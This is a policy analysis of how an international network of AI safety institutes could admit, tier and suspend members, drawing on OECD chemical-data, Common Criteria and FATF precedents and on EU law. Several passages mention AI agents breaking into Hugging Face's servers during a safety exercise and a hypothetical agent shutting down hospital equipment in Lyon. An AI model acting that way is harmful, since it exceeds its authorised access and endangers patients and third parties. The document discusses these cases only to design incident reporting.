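Combining the criteria quickly shortens the list of eligible members. For example, a rule could require every member to have a frontier developer at home and to have run models in the July 2025 agent exercise. If only American and Chinese companies count as frontier developers, no country would qualify, because neither the United States nor China took part in that exercise. Members could instead require any three of the eight criteria, or let strength in one make up for weakness in another. They would then have to agree on the weights, and every candidate would lobby for the ones that suited it.

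### An early comparison of three coalitions

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief written before the Network had met, compares three groups that might write safety standards, meaning agreed practices that others can adopt. It judges each group by its responsiveness (whether it can keep up with AI), legitimacy (whether others will trust and endorse the result) and technical expertise.

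| Coalition | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Testing methods and safety thresholds |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as incident response plans |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Terminology and compatibility between systems |

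ISO and IEC are private international bodies through which national standards organisations agree on technical standards. In August 2024 their AI committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members, including Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines. Only one body represents each country at ISO, so a safety institute would usually have to advise its national standards organisation rather than join as a member itself. The committee typically revises a standard every five years, which is very slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

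The scores are the brief's own judgements, and some are less certain than the table suggests. For example, the brief says a small group of rich countries might "slightly decrease" legitimacy, which is milder than a score of "low". The committee's low expertise could also be fixed fairly easily, since every country with an institute already took part and could send its own testers as advisers. The brief recommends using all three groups at once for different standards, with the institutes keeping the work consistent.

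The brief first assumed that like-minded countries would move fast. The Network took 20 months from its first meeting to finish one guidance document, which is still quick compared with a five-year revision cycle. The document covers automated tests and sets no safety thresholds, which were the brief's main example of what this group could do. The members have also become less alike. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, and a year later it asked its companies to hold models back from British testers.

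In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although the brief had expected American suspicion to be the main obstacle to working with China. The channel is close to the incident response plans the brief suggested, but a channel for messages is not yet a standard. Published accounts do not credit the safety institutes with negotiating it. Criticism of the channel's legitimacy followed within weeks. According to Ayush, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, argued that India and other countries had to be part of the consultation.

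The UAE is outside the Network but plans to check AI systems against ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, which gives some support to the wide committee. But WAM also lists guidance from NIST and from OWASP, a volunteer security group, among the documents the lab will check against. Outsiders evidently adopt useful documents that they had no vote on, so wide membership may matter less to the acceptance of published standards than the brief assumed.

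### Should members qualify by function or by trust?

Before the Network's first meeting, CSIS argued for selecting members by their ability to do its work. Candidates would have to show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and countries that fell short could cooperate through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD. The reasoning is that the Network exists to advance a science, and members who cannot contribute make that slower and more expensive. It also implies that any candidate able to do the work should be able to join, whatever its foreign policy.

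NIST already runs something like this for organisations. Its AI consortium, which had grown to more than 280 members, is open to those that can contribute expertise, products, data or models (MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026)). It admits capable applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, so an open rule can work at some scale. It is much harder to tell whether the rule produces good work, because NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

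Those who would base admission on trust rather than skill argue that test results can be misused. A log of the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards helps an engineer repair them, but it also helps an attacker defeat them again. More skilled readers can do more with the log for either purpose, so a rule based on skill may select the candidates who could do the most damage. This is a serious objection, and making the skill examination harder does not answer it.

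In practice, trust has sometimes overridden function altogether. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Few testing bodies are more capable than the institute, and Britain is a close ally. A senior US official said the reason was that the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. That sounds more like a wish to test the models first than a fear of leaks. By October Britain was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that access would continue but told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian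 Express).

For test methods and overall scores, selecting members by function works better, since competent users find errors and an adversary gains little from a scoring guide. The exception is advice on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, because it can also help someone who wants to use the model for a crime. The Network publishes general advice on elicitation, and AISI reports a Canadian argument for withholding the details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing the general advice but withholding those details seems sensible.

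Admission rules based on testing ability or alliance membership work poorly for incident alerts, because a hospital under attack needs the warning even if it has no testers and its government belongs to no alliance.

Full results on dangerous capabilities should go only to trusted members with testers who can check them. But the case for keeping these results secret weakens with time. If open-weight models reach a closed model's level on cyber tasks within four to seven months, as the British institute's comparison suggests, then when testers find that a closed model can carry out some attack, anyone could soon make the same finding with an open model. Members could release such findings on a schedule. Prompts that break a particular company's safeguards may stay dangerous for longer, until the company fixes the weakness.

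With unreleased models, trust has to come before skill. Skill still matters, because a tester who will learn nothing isn't worth the risk of a leak. But even a candidate that every member considers trustworthy and skilled could be refused a model. The developer has to agree to lend it, and Britain's experience suggests that the developer's home government may make the final decision.

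## How do observer status, staged admission and suspension work?

A country may have good testers but poor computer security, or a safety institute that exists mostly on paper. The Network has only one rank of membership, so its members must either give such a country the same standing as Britain and the United States or exclude it. Lower ranks, trial periods and a power to suspend would give them other options. Governments have used all three for decades in other fields, including chemical testing, computer security and the fight against money laundering.

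### Three tiers for the Network

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a tiered structure shortly before the Network's first meeting. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Say in decisions | Access | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established safety institute or equivalent body | Full vote; can lead working groups | All shared resources | Join all activities and help run the Network |
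| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Can follow decisions; no vote | Selected resources | Contribute to working groups; share relevant information |
| Observer member | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | None | Selected resources, within particular projects | Give expert advice |

In November 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore would clearly have been core members. Kenya, France and Australia had not yet launched institutes and might have started as associates, depending on how broadly the other members interpreted "equivalent body". Germany might also have started as an associate and might now have a case for promotion to core member.

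Adan, Guest and Araujo would also use the associate tier for countries that do serious safety work but that core members hesitate to work with closely, either because their cybersecurity is weak or for geopolitical reasons. China is their main example. The tier would then include both countries that lack testers, which can hire some and apply again in two years, and countries regarded as rivals, which could not earn promotion by training more staff. If both carry the same label, a country that only lacks testers may reasonably wonder whether its own promotion also depends on politics. Giving each associate written reasons for its rank would largely solve this.

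"All shared resources" also covers less than it seems to. Adan, Guest and Araujo advise against sharing unreleased models or companies' confidential technical details, even among the Network's core members. They expect developers to prefer separate deals with individual institutes, partly because some members are regulators and others are not. They also doubt that the Network could pressure developers, whereas the American and British governments can. The tiers would therefore mostly determine who sees test methods, evaluation software and some results.

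A small secretariat would coordinate the work. Britain and the United States would probably hold permanent places in it, and one to three other core members would take turns. This would almost create a fourth rank at the top, although secretariat members would have no extra votes.

The most practical part of the proposal is to try out newcomers in working groups with a single task and a fixed end date. If the cooperation goes badly, it ends with the project, and nobody has to expel anyone. But Adan, Guest and Araujo do not say how an associate would become a core member, how many votes it would need, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules, all of which older clubs have had to settle.

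### Chemical data: accepting before being accepted

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries must satisfy each country's regulator. If every regulator insisted on its own test methods, the company would have to pay for much the same animal studies several times. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) legally requires a member to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines now contain more than 160 test methods, and the principles cover how a laboratory plans, records, reports and archives its studies. The receiving government still decides for itself what the results mean.

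For acceptance to be compulsory, the OECD also requires that a national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory and that the programme has passed an OECD evaluation. Evaluating national programmes is much cheaper than visiting every laboratory in every country.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. The OECD describes the route, which has four main steps:

1. The government tells the OECD that it will adhere provisionally. It must now accept qualifying studies from OECD countries and full adherents, but they do not have to accept its studies.
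2. It builds a programme for inspecting its own laboratories. Meanwhile, its officials can attend the OECD working group on good laboratory practice, take training courses and go along as observers when experts evaluate other countries.
3. Three experts chosen by the working group visit the country, evaluate its programme and report back.
4. If the working group agrees that the country has fully implemented the rules, the OECD's governing Council can invite it to become a full adherent. The other participants must then accept its studies, and it has the same rights and obligations under the system as an OECD country.

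The last step leaves room for politics, since the Council "can" invite a country that has passed but apparently does not have to. Even an OECD member's programme must pass an evaluation before other participants have to accept its studies, and the OECD had not yet evaluated all its members when it wrote its guide for candidates. According to the OECD (2024), the experts re-evaluate every programme in member and full-adherent countries every ten years, and they made seven visits in 2023. Recognition can also be partial. Argentina was a full adherent only for industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries did not have to accept its studies of other products, such as medicines.

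The candidate has a strong reason to finish the one-way stage, because its laboratories gain no guaranteed foreign acceptance until it does. Existing participants have less reason to hurry, because their own test data already have access to the candidate's market and the candidate's laboratories are potential competitors. The OECD's *Participation Plan* slightly offsets this imbalance by charging provisional adherents nothing, while full adherents from outside the OECD pay 35% of the minimum fee for an associate of its chemicals committee.

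Thailand was a provisional adherent for at least seven years. CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *Malaysia signs up for safer lab practices with OECD partnership* (2013) already lists it as one in April 2013, and Modern Diplomacy's *Thailand joins OECD agreement on mutual acceptance of chemical safety data* (2020) reports that it became a full adherent in September 2020. The OECD did not cause all of the delay, since its Council approved Thailand's promotion in September 2019 and Thailand sent its letter of acceptance eleven months later.

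Still, provisional status has not become permanent. Seven countries outside the OECD are now full adherents (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand), and the OECD listed no provisional adherents in February 2023. A country that gave up before full adherence would not appear on either list, so the success rate may be lower than this suggests.

Countries can stay at the lowest rank for longer. The OECD's chemicals committee can ask "invitees" to individual meetings, and China had been one since June 2013 without becoming an adherent, which left a large gap in a system for chemicals. A country can also choose to stay at a low rank. India is a full adherent for test data, but in 2013 the Council invited it to take a higher rank in the committee's other work, and almost ten years later it had not accepted.

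### Where the savings come from

The OECD's best-known estimate, from *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, is that its chemical-safety programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year. Gross savings are about €318 million, and the programme costs about €8 million, including national delegates' time and travel. A few million euros of the savings come from shared paperwork and computer models, and nearly all the rest comes from not repeating tests.

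Pesticides account for about €207 million. Companies launch 11 new ones a year in the markets concerned, and the tests for each cost about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million in total. On average, a company sells a new pesticide in 3.5 regions of the world, so it faces regulators in 2.5 regions besides the first. The OECD assumes that without the system, those regulators would reject 35% of the data and the company would have to repeat the tests:

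2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million

The 35% comes from industry surveys and is the least certain number here, because nobody can observe what regulators would do without the system. If it were 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative, since regulators would be unlikely to accept as much as 65% of the data from tests that used different methods. The OECD's more recent *Chemical safety and biosafety* puts the annual savings at around €410 million.

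An AI arrangement could copy the admission procedure more easily than it could achieve the same savings. A pesticide is the same molecule in Brazil and Japan, this year and next, whereas AI models change every few months and their scores depend on the test conditions. AI testers also have nothing like 160 agreed methods that a member could be obliged to respect. An AI evaluation usually costs far less than €21.5 million, so avoiding a second one saves less money, though it may save scarce staff time. Disagreements between graders in the Network's exercises suggest that a second test by another institute can even be worth paying for.

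Inspecting the inspectors seems more useful. Members could watch a candidate institute at work, though they would have to repeat their visits much more often than every ten years.

### Security certificates: issuing them and accepting them

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept one another's certificates, so a manufacturer doesn't need a new one for each country.

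The arrangement has two classes of member. Authorising members run a certification body whose certificates the others recognise. Consuming members recognise those certificates but issue none of their own under the arrangement. A consuming member becomes an authorising member by setting up a certification body and letting experts from authorising members observe it at work on real products, a procedure known as shadow certification. If the experts are satisfied and the other members agree, they recognise the new body's certificates too. Experts from other members periodically reassess each certification body.

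Countries have moved in both directions between the two classes of membership. Singapore became an authorising member in 2019, and in the same year Britain closed its own certification scheme and became a consuming member. Finland and Greece signed as consuming members in 2000 and were still in that class more than twenty years later. This does not seem to have done them much harm, since they can buy certified products without paying for a certification body and have a seat on the management committee. A permanent lower tier is much easier to defend when it gives countries most of the benefits they joined to get.

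Members have found it harder to keep recognising certificates from more thorough evaluations. The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product. (A higher level doesn't by itself mean a more secure product.) Members recognised certificates up to level 4 until 2014, when they adopted a text that cut general recognition to level 2. They can still recognise some more demanding evaluations, but only if the evaluators used a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of security requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and manufacturers have written together for one type of product.

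The members cut back mutual recognition because evaluations at the higher levels relied heavily on each laboratory's judgement. Two laboratories could award the same level after doing rather different work, and a foreign government had little way of knowing. The evaluations were also slow and expensive, and a certificate might arrive after the manufacturer had moved on to a new version. With a common profile, laboratories carry out the same specified tests, which makes their results easier to compare. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise one another's higher-level certificates under a separate agreement.

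Joint AI tests are at a similar stage. Institutes can agree on a public benchmark fairly easily, but the result of a long attempt to get dangerous behaviour out of a model depends on the testers' skill. If the Network's members ever promise to accept one another's results, they should begin with tests they have specified in detail. Promising to trust any member's judgement of whether a model is dangerous would repeat the mistake that the Common Criteria members spent years correcting.

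### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries founded it in 1989. Its members are mostly large economies, but the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also members.

The Task Force first considers whether a country is important enough to join, based on the size of its economy and banking sector, its openness to international finance, its population, and its role in its region. It also considers the geographical balance of the whole group. The candidate's government then makes a written political commitment to the standards and to active participation, and the members can admit it as an observer. Its evaluation should begin within three years. Indonesia became an observer in 2018 and a member in October 2023. Israel and Saudi Arabia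 each took about three or four years to move from observer to member.

The main step is an evaluation by assessors from other governments, who study the country's laws and visit to interview officials and banks. They rate its rules against 40 recommendations and separately rate how well the system works in practice on 11 measures, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. All members can question the draft report before they adopt it. Existing members go through the same kind of evaluation, so passing once is not enough. An AI arrangement has good reason to rate rules and results separately too, since an institute can look qualified on paper before it has tested anything.

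Observers to the Task Force are mainly international organisations that do related work, including the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and Interpol. Countries that are too small or marginal for a seat take part through nine regional bodies, which are associate members. These bodies evaluate their own members against the Task Force's standards, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to those standards through them. Kenya, for instance, belongs to the body for eastern and southern Africa.

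This gives the Task Force very wide reach while keeping its decision-making group small, but it is rather hard on countries outside that group. In February 2024 the Task Force put Kenya on its public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, which can make banks elsewhere more cautious about doing business there. Kenya has no seat of its own among the members who make these decisions. An AI testing arrangement with regional associates would have the same problem if its core members started publishing judgements about everyone else.

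The Task Force has enforced its standards by threatening to suspend members. In 2000 it announced that it would suspend Austria on a fixed date unless the government moved to abolish anonymous savings accounts. In 2012 it gave Turkey a few months to pass an adequate law against the financing of terrorism. Both countries acted in time to avoid suspension. The demands were specific, and each government could meet them by changing a law.

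Russia's case was different because the immediate reason for its suspension was the war in Ukraine, which a change in Russian banking law would not have addressed. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, the other members removed Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards, evaluations and membership, and later from project teams. They suspended its membership on 24 February 2023, on the grounds that its conduct violated the group's principles of security and international cooperation. Russia still had to apply the standards and pay its contributions, and it remained an active member of the regional body for Eurasia, which kept it indirectly linked to the group.

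The OECD had acted faster. On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion, it stopped all invitations to Russia in chemicals bodies where Russia was only an invitee. In a biotechnology working party, where Russia had the higher rank of participant, the OECD Council suspended it on 8 March. The two dates are close, but they suggest that one practical advantage of observer status is that hosts can stop inviting an observer immediately, without deciding whether it has lost a right.

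### Who decides, and what a veto does

The Task Force decides by consensus. The OECD Council normally acts by agreement of all its members, although a member that dislikes a decision can abstain and let the others go ahead. New entrants to the Common Criteria arrangement need the consent of existing members. None of these bodies admits members by a bare majority, probably because joining creates obligations between the newcomer and every existing member.

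A unanimity rule makes admission harder as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of approving a candidate and decides independently. With ten members, the candidate has about a 60% chance of unanimous approval (0.95 to the power of ten), and with twenty, about 36%. If seven votes out of ten are enough, the candidate is almost certain to get in. Real governments influence each other and often trade favours, so these numbers are only a guide to the direction of the effect.

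A veto also lets a member hold up a qualified candidate indefinitely over something unrelated, such as a trade dispute. Defenders of the veto argue that members who have to share secrets with a newcomer should be able to refuse. That is a good reason to let each member control its own secrets, but a weaker reason to let one member stop nine others from sharing test methods with the newcomer.

The rule on suspension affects how willing members are to admit new ones. If removing a member requires everyone's agreement, including the accused member's, then admission is practically irreversible, and cautious governments will refuse any applicant they have doubts about. If the other members can suspend a member by a large majority, admitting the wrong one does less harm. So a group that wants to grow probably needs a workable way to suspend members before it loosens its entry requirements.

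Sponsorship is another way to admit members. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a worldwide association of computer-emergency teams, asks an applicant to find two existing members as sponsors, and a sponsor visits the team to check how it works. The applicant is therefore judged by people who have dealt with it and who risk some of their own reputation. This suits incident reporting well, where the main concern is whether a team answers its messages and keeps information confidential. However, a capable team from a country with few contacts may not find a sponsor. An arrangement could reduce this problem by appointing sponsors for applicants that have none.

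### When the suspended member reports incidents

Suspending a country from an incident-reporting arrangement can hurt the remaining members too, whereas suspending it from a standards committee mainly reduces its own influence. If the suspended country hosts a large developer and one of that developer's AI agents starts breaking into foreign computers, the other members may lose the earliest warning. The suspended country also stops receiving their alerts, so an attack they already understand may keep spreading from machines on its territory.

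Older international bodies offer only limited guidance here. The Task Force sets and enforces standards, while national financial-intelligence units exchange case information through a separate body, the Egmont Group, so suspension from the Task Force does not automatically end those exchanges. The OECD's decision to stop inviting Russia covered its working party on chemical accidents, but that body works on prevention and preparedness, so missing its meetings does not mean missing accident alerts.

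An AI arrangement could follow the Task Force's example and keep the two functions separate. A suspended member would lose its vote and its access to confidential test results but still send and receive short incident alerts. A hostile government could, however, use the alerts to find targets, or send false ones to waste everyone's time. Leaving out technical details would reduce some of this risk, and members could check an alert from a suspended member before acting on it. If the member has already abused the alerts, cutting it off may do less harm than letting it continue.

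There is also a risk for members in good standing, because a government that expects to lose its seat over an embarrassing report has a strong reason to withhold it. Members should therefore punish governments for concealing incidents, never for reporting them.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration for an arrangement among governments that share both AI tests and incident alerts. It assumes the members have already agreed on an admission standard. The time periods and voting majorities are reasonable guesses, and members could change them without altering the design.

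> 1. Any government body that tests AI models may apply. Within 90 days, the members shall admit it as an associate by a two-thirds vote or refuse in writing, with reasons.

The deadline prevents members from rejecting an applicant by never replying. Written reasons tell it whether the obstacle is one it can remove.

> 2. An associate shall report incidents from the day it joins. It shall receive all incident alerts and shared test methods, but no confidential results and no vote.

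Unlike the OECD's one-way stage, the clause lets newcomers receive alerts. Withholding alerts from a newcomer would give it a reason to qualify faster but would leave other people exposed in the meantime. The confidential results and the vote remain as rewards for qualifying.

> 3. Within two years, testers from three members shall watch the associate run an evaluation. They shall publish their findings, leaving out dangerous details.

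This arrangement combines the OECD's three-expert visit with shadow certification. Two years is much shorter than Thailand's wait. The testers examine the candidate's work as well as its documents, and publication makes it harder to fail a good candidate for private reasons.

> 4. If the associate meets the standard, it shall become a member after six months unless one third of the members object in writing.

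Most clubs require a positive decision to promote a candidate. Under this line, a qualified associate moves up by default. In a group of ten, it would take four objectors to stop a promotion, so one unfriendly government could not block it, but a sizeable group with serious doubts could. The members might still be tempted to write a harsher inspection report, which is another reason to publish the report.

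> 5. Membership gives no right to an unreleased model or to another member's secrets. Whoever provides such material shall decide who receives it.

Without this line, members with sensitive material would probably insist on a veto over admission. The drawback is that a new member may be excluded from the most interesting work, as any institute could be today.

> 6. Two thirds of the other members may suspend a member that leaks confidential material, conceals an incident, falsifies a report or refuses inspection. Reporting an incident shall never be a ground for suspension.

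The accused member doesn't vote, so it cannot block its own suspension. The grounds for suspension cover only conduct inside the arrangement, so they would not have covered the Task Force's suspension of Russia. Members could add armed aggression as a ground. They would then not have to improvise a decision in a crisis, but the change might discourage some governments from joining, and a member suspended on that ground could do nothing within the arrangement to restore its position.

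> 7. A suspended member shall lose its vote and its access to confidential results. It shall continue to send and receive incident alerts, unless it has abused them.

A member that leaked a test log would still receive alerts about dangerous AI agents that had escaped human control, but it would lose access to those alerts if it used one to attack a hospital.

> 8. A suspension shall end after one year unless two thirds of the other members renew it. Members may require a new inspection first.

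Many suspensions continue because nobody wants to reopen the argument. A time limit on suspension forces the other members to review the case, and an inspection lets the suspended member show what it has fixed.

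## How can the European Union take part when it holds only some of the powers?

A government that joins a testing or incident-reporting arrangement can normally keep its promises because it controls its own testers, regulators and security services. The European Union controls only some of these. It can fine a company for failing to report an incident, but it cannot make a member state's intelligence service share what it knows about one. The Union still has a seat in the Network, and the other members have good reason to want it there because its rules apply to any frontier model on sale in Europe.

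### What the Union decides and what its members keep

The Union has only the legal powers, called competences, that its member states have given it by treaty. It has exclusive competence over tariffs and the conservation of fish stocks, so member states cannot legislate on these by themselves. It shares competence over the single market, where member states can make their own rules on anything the Union's rules do not yet cover. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

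The AI Act is mainly single-market law, so it rests on a power the Union shares with its member states. But a shared power can become exclusive to the Union when it comes to treaties with other countries. If France signed a treaty with Canada that interfered with the Union's common rules, those rules would no longer apply uniformly across the Union. In a 1971 case about road transport, the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, therefore held that member states may not make such treaties.

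In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), national ministers in the Council of the European Union applied this reasoning to an AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation. They concluded that only the Union should join, because the convention and the AI Act largely overlap. They also wrote that each future agreement needs its own assessment, so the decision does not settle who should belong to a testing network.

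National security is the hard case because one test can serve two purposes. If evaluators find that a model can break into a hospital's network, the same log is evidence of a dangerous product, which falls under the Union's powers, and of a possible weapon, which interests national security services.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a commercial model that intelligence agencies also use. However, it leaves member states' national security powers untouched, and the Union's treaties let any member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could invoke that right to withhold a log its own institute had produced, even if the log concerned a commercial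 model.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive, and has no separate legal identity. The AI Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. This matters for membership because a government that sends the Office a secret has legally sent it to the Commission.

The Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The most capable, broadly those trained with more computation than the Act's threshold, count as models "with systemic risk". National authorities have no parallel power to supervise the models themselves. "Exclusive competence" here refers only to who enforces the Act, not to who may sign treaties about AI.

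Developers have had to comply with the rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's first choice, with these powers in reserve.

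The power to evaluate models is the most relevant to the Network. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the rule, lets the Office evaluate a model either to check a developer's compliance when the documents it has supplied are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the computers that host it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own staff have, and can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Britain's institute, by contrast, depends on voluntary agreements. On paper, the AI Office is one of the best-equipped members of the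 Network, though it has had these enforcement powers for only a few months.

The Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The definition requires actual harm, so it does not cover an agent that escapes its test environment but is caught before it causes any. Members of a shared arrangement who want reports of such near misses would have to request them separately.

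The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise. A company in that position might argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission could reply that an attack on somebody else's servers is no longer a laboratory test, and that developers must also assess systemic risks from a model's development. It is unclear who would win, and the uncertainty affects the kind of incident that other governments most want to hear about.

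The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, widened the Office's role on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. The developer of a high-risk system under the Office's supervision reports serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the developer's home country. The amending law also gave companies more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules on models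 therefore probably matter more for now.

### Six ways to take part

International bodies have admitted the Union in at least six ways.

| Form | Example | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sole member | Atlantic tuna commission | The Union, with one vote |
| Member beside its states | The Network | No published rule |
| Alternating member | UN Food and Agriculture Organization; Codex Alimentarius | The Union or its states, depending on the item |
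| A seat of its own in a consensus body | Financial Action Task Force | Members decide by consensus |
| Party to a treaty | Council of Europe AI convention | Undecided; the Union wants 27 votes |
| Observer | UN General Assembly | States only |

Membership for the Union alone works in the tuna commission because conserving fish stocks is an exclusive Union power. France has a separate seat there, but only for its islands off Newfoundland, which are outside the Union. If the Union alone represented its member states in an AI arrangement, nobody could speak for Europe's security services.

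Both the European Commission and France belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the Network's mission statement, members agreed to work "in line with our mandates", which lets the Commission stay out of anything beyond its powers. But they did not say which subjects the Commission would speak on and which France would. France's institute, founded in early 2025, answers partly to the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, so it can deal with subjects that the Commission cannot.

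The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) changed its constitution in 1991 to admit the Union's predecessor. An organisation can join if its member states have transferred powers to it, including the power to make decisions that bind them, and if most of those states already belong to the FAO. When it applies, it submits a declaration listing the subjects on which it has competence. Before each meeting, the Union or its member states say who is competent for each agenda item and who will vote. On each item, either the member states vote or the Union casts one vote for each member state entitled to vote, so the Union's membership adds no votes to the European total. The Union cannot hold office or sit on certain restricted committees.

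The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, admitted the Union on similar terms in 2003, but the Union can vote there only for member states whose delegates are present. This can matter in a close vote. In 2012 Codex voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for residues of ractopamine, a livestock growth drug that the Union bans.

The European Commission is a full member of the Financial Action Task Force, alongside 14 of the Union's member states. The other 13 belong to a regional associate body, so the Commission's seat gives them an indirect link to the main group. Because the Task Force decides by consensus, representing some states twice causes less trouble. An extra vote brings little advantage, though an extra seat still adds another opportunity to object.

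The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention left the voting question until later, and the adopted text does not allocate votes. The Commission represented the Union in the talks, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The parties must agree their own rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. The Union will ask for 27 votes, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that the member states join too.

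The Union ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Union is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. In June, the Dutch government's treaty record listed the Union's ratification as the only one, so the convention was not yet in force (Verdragenbank, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

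The same record lists 19 other signatories, none of them a member state of the Union. If all of them ratified and had one vote each, a Union with 27 votes would have a majority of the 46. Any one of them could block that, since the rules of procedure require consensus. But the convention is open to all members of the Council of Europe, which include every member state of the Union. If the other parties refused the Union its 27 votes, the 27 member states could still join with one vote each. Even with a majority, the Union could not rewrite the convention, because amendments need every party's acceptance.

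Observer status avoids these arguments. In the UN General Assembly, the Union can speak and present proposals, but cannot vote or put forward candidates. Observer status would be enough for an arrangement that only discusses test methods. It makes less sense for incident reporting, since the Union's regulator may hold a report that the other members need.

### A hospital in Lyon

Suppose a company in Paris has developed a general-purpose model with systemic risk. An agent running on it gets into the network of a hospital in Lyon and shuts down equipment, and a patient suffers serious harm. The company's records show that the agent has also been probing hospitals in Toronto.

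The company must report to the AI Office. A code of practice that most of the relevant developers have signed sets deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company must also tell a French authority if that is "appropriate". In this case it plainly should, since the hospital needs help and the police may have a crime to investigate.

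The company could warn Toronto directly, which is the fastest route. The reporting duty doesn't forbid this, but the company must leave out patient data and may have promised some customers confidentiality. It may also prefer to wait until its lawyers have read everything.

If the company stays silent, the AI Office or the French government can warn Canada, but secrecy rules limit what they can send. The main rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the Union if they have a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees adequate protection. The Network's mission statement contains no such guarantee. Even if it did, the rule, read literally, would not cover most of the Network's institutes, because they are not regulators. A Canadian privacy regulator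 might qualify for a confidential file that Canada's AI safety institute could not receive.

The same article preserves existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Office could therefore probably send Canada a short alert describing how the agent behaves and which software it attacks, without the company's trade secrets. The members could make this more reliable by adding a box to the incident form where the developer agrees in advance to let the Office forward such an alert. The secrecy rule mostly protects the company's information, so the company's consent would normally remove the main obstacle.

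If Canada's institute asks whether other versions of the model behave in the same way, the AI Office is the right body to answer, because it can demand documents from the company and test the model, though it would have to remove confidential details before replying. If Canada asks whether a foreign intelligence service was directing the agent, France would have to answer. In the Council of Europe, ministers have told the Commission to avoid discussing national security or taking any position on it. Recital 167 of the AI Act also says that everyone applying the Act should protect national security interests and classified information. The French services may have classified the answer and never told the AI Office.

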